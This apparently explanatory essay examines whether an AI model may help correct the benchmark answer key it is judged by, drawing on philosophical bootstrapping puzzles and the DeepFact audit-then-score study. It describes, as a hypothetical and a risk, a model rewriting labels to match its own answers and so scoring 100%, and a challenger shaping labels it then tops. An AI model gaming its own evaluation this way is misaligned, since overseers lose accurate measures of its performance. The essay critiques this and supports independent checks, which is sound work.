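The model's errors then total 28 + 4 + 28 = 60, so its true accuracy is about 94%. Reviewing only the disagreements would have put it at 96.8%. The labels contain about 48 + 4 + 28 = 80 errors, so the model is more accurate than the labels. But the estimate of the model's accuracy relies on only six errors in a sample of 200. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 96%, which includes the model's original score of 92%.

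## Whether a model may help correct the test it is judged by

In the last example, reviewers decided whether the label or the model's answer was right in each disagreement. Suppose the benchmark's makers had instead changed every label to match the model's answer. A model that had originally matched 920 of 1,000 labels would then score 100%, but so would one that had matched only 300, and the scores would no longer show which model was better.

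The answer key might still improve. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions with 500 wrong labels, replacing every label with the answers of a model that gets 2% of the questions wrong would leave 200 wrong labels. A model that gets 30% wrong would leave 3,000. Each model would score 100% on its own key, so no one could tell from the scores whether the key had improved.

### Roxanne's gas gauge

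Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000, and Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, goes through it step by step. Roxanne's car has a gas gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no reason to believe that it is or that it isn't. Each day she looks at the gauge and reasons:

1. The gauge reads "F".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion, the gauge matches the tank.

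After many days of this, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has never put a dipstick in the tank.

Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so reliabilism implies she is justified in believing steps 1 and 2. The remaining steps seem to follow by ordinary reasoning, yet hardly anyone thinks she has learned anything about the gauge.

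Philosophers disagree about which step is at fault. Vogel blames the last one, because he thinks we may not use a rule to establish its own reliability. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, thinks the mistake comes earlier. He imagines testing his color vision by having someone hold up colored cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red, and therefore that his color vision worked. Cohen argues that he isn't entitled to claim even this one success, because his only evidence of the card's color is how it looks to him. If he had established a long run of successes, he could reasonably conclude that his color vision is reliable.

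Cohen's diagnosis applies to a model that rewrites the labels it is judged by. Averaging 1,000 results to estimate accuracy is fine, but counting a match as a success is a mistake when the label is a copy of the model's answer.

Titelbaum explains why such a check is worthless. Roxanne knows in advance that she will conclude the gauge matches the tank, whatever it reads. He calls this a "no-lose" investigation because it could support the gauge but never count against it. In another of his examples, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully, or to make up convincing ones if he has had none. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king learns nothing because he would have heard similar stories either way.

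Cohen's best-known example concerns a single judgment rather than a track record. His son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop may be white under red lights. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it must be red, and therefore it can't be a white table under red lights. This would be far too easy a way to rule out the lights, and philosophers call the puzzle the problem of easy knowledge. In a later version, quoted in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, the son has no doubts to overcome and just wants to know how his father can tell.

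One could dismiss a gold label in the same way, by arguing that the model answers B, so the answer is B, so the label A is wrong. This argument would give someone unsure whether to believe the model or the label no new reason to believe the model.

### Alston's goldfinch

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared such arguments to asking a man whether he is honest, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. But some circles of this kind seem unavoidable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines that you think you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To check, he can look for himself or examine a photograph, but both rely on sight. Even a finding that 97% of a large sample of such beliefs were true would depend on people's senses.

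Alston calls this epistemic circularity. Anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on the senses being reliable, even though that claim is not itself a premise. He argues that if we can be justified in believing what we see without first proving that our senses are reliable, then a good track record can still justify the belief that they are, though it can't persuade someone who doubts the senses. He later acknowledged that one could say the same of gazing into a crystal ball, since if it is reliable, its own record can show that it is. The argument therefore does not help us choose between eyesight and crystal balls.

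People can often check an AI model's answer independently by adding up the numbers, running the program or following the patient, just as they can check a gas gauge with a dipstick. A defender of the self-correcting model might reply that human judgment is ultimately circular too. But Alston was discussing basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, which we apparently cannot check without using them. Neither a gas gauge nor an AI model is a basic source, so the circularity he described does not justify skipping the checks we can make.

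Trusting nothing until someone has proved it reliable would also be a mistake. The proof would need a trusted source, which leads back to the problem of the criterion. Titelbaum requires only that the investigation be able to reach a conclusion unfavorable to the model.

### Experts who label data by their own theory

Human experts can create a similar circle without AI. In *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics* (2014), Riezler borrows an example from the philosophy of physics. Children are sitting on a balanced seesaw, and we want to test the law that the total of weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. We can measure the distances with a tape. But if we can weigh the children only with a balance scale, we have to assume the law to test it, because the scale works by the same law. A spring scale would solve the problem because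 it doesn't rely on that law.

In language research, the same expert may write a grammar, label sentences by choosing among the analyses the grammar allows, and then decide which features of a sentence a model should use to predict those labels. Riezler argues that if the model scores well, this shows only that the expert applied the same ideas consistently. High agreement between experts does not solve this problem if they share the same unstated assumptions.

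He suggests three ways to get labels that do not depend on the theory:

- Ask ordinary people, who need instructions in plain words and can't fall back on the experts' shared assumptions.
- Judge a system by how much it helps with some other task. When researchers compared programs that analyze grammar by how well they improved a search of biomedical texts, the ranking differed from the usual one.
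- Use data that people produced for their own purposes, such as translations.

Ordinary people are a poor replacement for experts in some fields. ImageNet's paid workers often accepted the wrong breed of terrier, and few people could check a FrontierMath problem. The other two suggestions are more promising for expert work. For example, a patient's later health does not depend on the radiologist's theory or the model's.

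Riezler's argument also means that a label is not independent evidence just because a human wrote it. If the labeler and the model's developer share a theory, the labels may favor the model even though the model had no role in creating or correcting them.

### Four views of who may correct whom

A particularist can overturn a label when another particular judgment is more certain than the label. This works well for the olympiad problem with the missing pair (9, 2), because the arithmetic is more certain than the label or any general claim about the model or the people who wrote the key. The main difficulty is that there may be no such judgment on hard questions. People can also feel sure and be wrong. In the fact-checking study described below, experts reported high confidence but judged only 60.8% of a set of test claims correctly.

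Methodists would settle the dispute by asking which method has the better record. This need not be circular. If Roxanne compares her gauge with a dipstick 100 times and they always agree, she can reasonably trust the gauge the next day without using the dipstick. Chisholm rejected the empiricists' version of methodism but left open the possibility that someone would find a better one. But a method may be less reliable in disputes than its overall record suggests. In the earlier example, a model that was right about 98% of all questions was right in only 490 of its 690 disagreements with the labels (71%). Its record may also come mostly from questions that were easy to check, while the disputed ones are hard.

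Others would revise both sides together. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that we justify rules of reasoning by fitting them to the particular inferences we accept, and that we also give up inferences that break rules we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. Depaul (1988), in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, defends this approach because it lets us start with both particular judgments and general principles. He notes that Rawls's early version, from 1951, started with particular judgments and was therefore a form of particularism.

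This is probably the closest description of how careful benchmark makers work. ReImageNet, for example, repeatedly revised its definitions to fit the pictures and its labels to fit the definitions. Similarly, one strange answer from a strong model may be a reason to recheck a label, but 50 strange answers to easy questions are a reason to trust the model less.

The main objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. If a model rewrites the answer key to match its own answers, the two agree on every question and are therefore in equilibrium. Critics of Rawls similarly complained that his starting judgments were too weak to support a moral theory. To keep a model from reaching agreement simply by rewriting the key, some of the judgments have to come from outside the model and be hard to give up.

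Comparing the labels with the model's answers cannot show which is more accurate, because, as the algebra showed, swapping their error rates leaves the number of disagreements unchanged. A third source of evidence, such as a biopsy or a computer-checked proof, can help decide between them. A skeptic could doubt the biopsy too, and then whatever we cite in its favor, but that kind of doubt applies to all knowledge. It gives no reason to favor the label over the model, or to stop using biopsies.

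### How thermometers came to correct the senses

In the history of the thermometer, a rough standard helped produce a better one. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have known the first thermometers worked when there was no thermometer to check them against.

People first judged temperature by touch. Early instruments called thermoscopes had no numbered scale, but the liquid or air in them expanded when things felt hotter and contracted when they felt colder. This rough agreement with touch was a reason to trust them. Thermoscopes then proved more consistent than touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for the same water, so people could reasonably conclude that their hands were misleading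 them.

Scientists needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to make a numbered temperature scale. Later experiments with better instruments showed that water boils at somewhat different temperatures depending on the vessel and the air dissolved in it, so scientists could then define the fixed point more carefully. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which people adopt an imperfect standard, use it to build something better, and then use the result to correct the standard.

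This differs from what Roxanne did because the instruments could have failed. Nobody would have had a reason to accept a thermoscope whose liquid rose and fell without any relation to what people felt. Even after people accepted the thermoscope, they used it to correct the senses in particular cases, and its readings still agreed with the senses in most others. By the same reasoning, a model's answers on the few labels it disputes are worth considering if it matches nearly all the clear ones, but not if its answers would replace 700 labels out of 1,000.

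In the 1840s, thermometers filled with different substances disagreed, and the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault had no better instrument to settle the matter. He tested whether thermometers of the same type at least agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. His test could eliminate a bad type of instrument, but instruments that agreed could still all be wrong. Similarly, asking a model the same question repeatedly can show that its answers are unreliable, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

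A model's agreement with people is weaker evidence than a thermoscope's was. A thermoscope works because air and liquids expand when heated, which has nothing to do with human opinion. Most AI models learn from human writing and human labels, so they can inherit the mistakes they are supposed to correct, as EVA-02 apparently did on ImageNet.

### Evidence that does not depend on the model

Researchers can avoid bootstrapping by treating a model's disagreement with a label as a reason to recheck the label, then using other evidence to decide whether it is correct. Epoch AI, for example, had people review the errors that AI had flagged in FrontierMath before changing any scores.

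A disputed label in SciFact, a test of scientific claims, shows how this works outside mathematics. The claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" is labeled "true". In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that their fact-checking model disagreed. The abstract behind the label describes a study of 1,577 women with breast cancer and 1,513 without it, which found no convincing link between common versions of the gene and the disease. However, the odds of having breast cancer were an estimated 2.26 times as high for carriers of one rare mutation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 5.15. A reader can see from this, without trusting the model, that the claim is too broad for its evidence.

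In another SciFact dispute, the claim is that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A large study had found no increase, and the label is "true". The model rejected the claim, citing newer studies that linked longer use to cardiovascular disease more broadly, including high blood pressure. But high blood pressure is not a serious cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, so the newer studies could be right and the claim still true as worded. A reviewer who checked only that the studies exist and are recent might change the label too quickly.

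### DeepFact's dispute procedure

Huang and colleagues, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, built a whole benchmark around such disputes. It tests whether AI fact-checkers can judge deep research reports, which are long answers that AI agents compile from many sources. Checking one sentence can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of them. The procedure, called audit-then-score, has four steps:

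1. A fact-checking model, the challenger, judges each claim in the benchmark.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, it has to submit evidence and a written explanation.
3. An auditor compares this with the explanation for the current label and accepts the change only if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the benchmark, which is then used to score the challenger.

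To test the procedure, the researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each proposed six research questions. AI systems wrote reports on them, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students received full pay only if they passed a hidden test.

The hidden test consisted of 143 claims mixed in with the others. For 120 of them, the researchers took real sentences from the reports and inserted an error, such as a wrong citation, cause and effect reversed, or a finding stretched to cover cases the study had not examined. They modeled these errors on mistakes AI systems had made in an earlier trial. Because they had inserted the errors themselves, they did not have to search the literature and only had to confirm that each change was an error. For the other 23, they chose narrow claims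 with a clear citation, such as a specific statistic. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each one. A month after the study, the experts saw how the researchers had made the test and agreed with 99.3% of its answers.

These hidden claims are the dipstick that Roxanne lacked, because neither the experts nor the challengers could change their answers. The experts first labeled everything alone, then ruled on the objections of three successive challengers:

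| Round | Challenger | Experts' accuracy on the hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the change of task. An expert working alone has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two arguments. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time. On the test set, the three rounds of auditing took only about a third of the experts' effort.

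Because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, the experts' 60.8% mostly reflects how many planted errors they missed. They may have done better on ordinary claims, most of which were true. Some of their later improvement may have come from becoming more suspicious, since rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. Some may also have come from looking at the disputed claims a second time rather than from the model's evidence. To separate the two, another group of experts would have had to recheck the same claims without a model.

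### When reviewers are swayed

If an auditor always gave in to the challenger, the model would again be rewriting its own answer key. In the first round of auditing, there were 40 hidden claims on which the experts had been wrong and the model right, and the experts changed their minds on 32 of them (80%). On another 23 hidden claims, the experts had been right and the model wrong, and the experts gave in on four (17%).

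The experts scored 80.4%, better than either they or the model had done alone. They would have scored 73% if they had adopted the model's verdict every time, so they did not simply defer to it. But the procedure did not fix the 16 claims that both the experts and the model had gotten wrong, which made up more than half of the 28 errors left after the round.

Four out of 23 is a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 39%. But even 17% can do a lot of damage if the challenger is weak. Suppose that auditors accept 80% of correct challenges and 17.4% of mistaken ones (4/23). For the answer key with 10,000 questions and 500 wrong labels, under the same assumptions as before, the results would be:

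| Challenger's true error rate | Correct challenges accepted | Mistaken challenges accepted | Wrong labels afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 280 of 350 | 496 of 2,850 | 716 |
| 5% | 380 of 475 | 83 of 475 | 203 |
| 2% | 392 of 490 | 33 of 190 | 141 |

The weakest challenger makes the key worse because it raises so many mistaken objections that even a fairly careful auditor accepts more mistaken ones than correct ones. The best challenger leaves fewer wrong labels than the 200 that would remain if it rewrote the key alone. A benchmark maker should therefore measure a model's accuracy on questions with secure answers before letting it challenge the rest. Huang and colleagues plan to do this by starting a new round of auditing only when a challenger beats the current benchmark's accuracy on the hidden claims.

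Reviewers may be easier to sway outside their own specialty. In an early trial, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first. For example, someone who studied how language models learn from rewards had trouble checking a report on how models retrieve documents. Adding such reviewers increased agreement but didn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. The trial involved deference to another person, but reviewers would probably have the same trouble checking a model's argument.

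Sometimes even experts cannot follow the evidence well enough to decide whether the label or the model is right. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of the 188 SciFact labels on which researchers tested it. The researchers found that the abstract did not support the label in 12 of those cases. For the other 17, experts compared the two explanations without knowing which was the model's. They favored the label in six cases and the model in four, and could not decide the other seven.

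The researchers nevertheless estimated the model's accuracy at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. They counted the model as right in the first 12 cases and in 40% of the other 17, including the undecided ones. But an abstract that fails to support a label does not prove the opposite verdict. If, of these cases, only the four that experts decided in the model's favor count as right, its accuracy is 86.7%. It would be better to leave the undecided cases out of the score, as Alibaba's team set aside questions in Humanity's Last Exam that it could not settle.

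### Models as auditors

Expert time is scarce, so Huang and colleagues also tried using models as auditors. When one model reviewed another's verdicts, the resulting verdicts were more accurate on the hidden claims than the originals. Which model was the stronger, the reviewer or the reviewed, made little difference. The researchers concluded that the evidence the two models had found mattered more than which one judged it.

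Huang and colleagues plan to use mostly models for future updates. This makes the procedure more like Roxanne's, especially when the auditor and challenger share an underlying model, as two of the three pairs in the study did. The auditor and challenger could accept each other's mistakes, and the labels would slowly come to reflect the models' tendencies. The researchers recognize this danger and plan to bring experts back whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

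The published scores already raise a version of the problem. DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three rounds, so it helped to shape the labels on which it then came first. With GPT-4.1, it scored 83.4%, while the best competing system scored 69.1%. Most of the competitors never got a chance to dispute a label. The researchers skipped further rounds because none of these systems had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. That is good evidence that DeepFact-Eval deserved first place, since it could not influence those answers. It is weaker evidence for the size of the lead. (SmolAgents, the challenger in the first round, scored only 68.8%, so a chance to dispute the labels did not guarantee a high score.)

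The hidden claims are also a limited test of the auditors, because most contain errors that the researchers planted and could recognize, such as a reversed cause or a false citation. If the same scientific mistake appeared in the published papers, the models' answers and the experts' own beliefs, the experts could judge every hidden claim correctly and still approve a wrong label elsewhere. Finding that mistake would take a new experiment, which none of DeepFact's fact-checkers can run.
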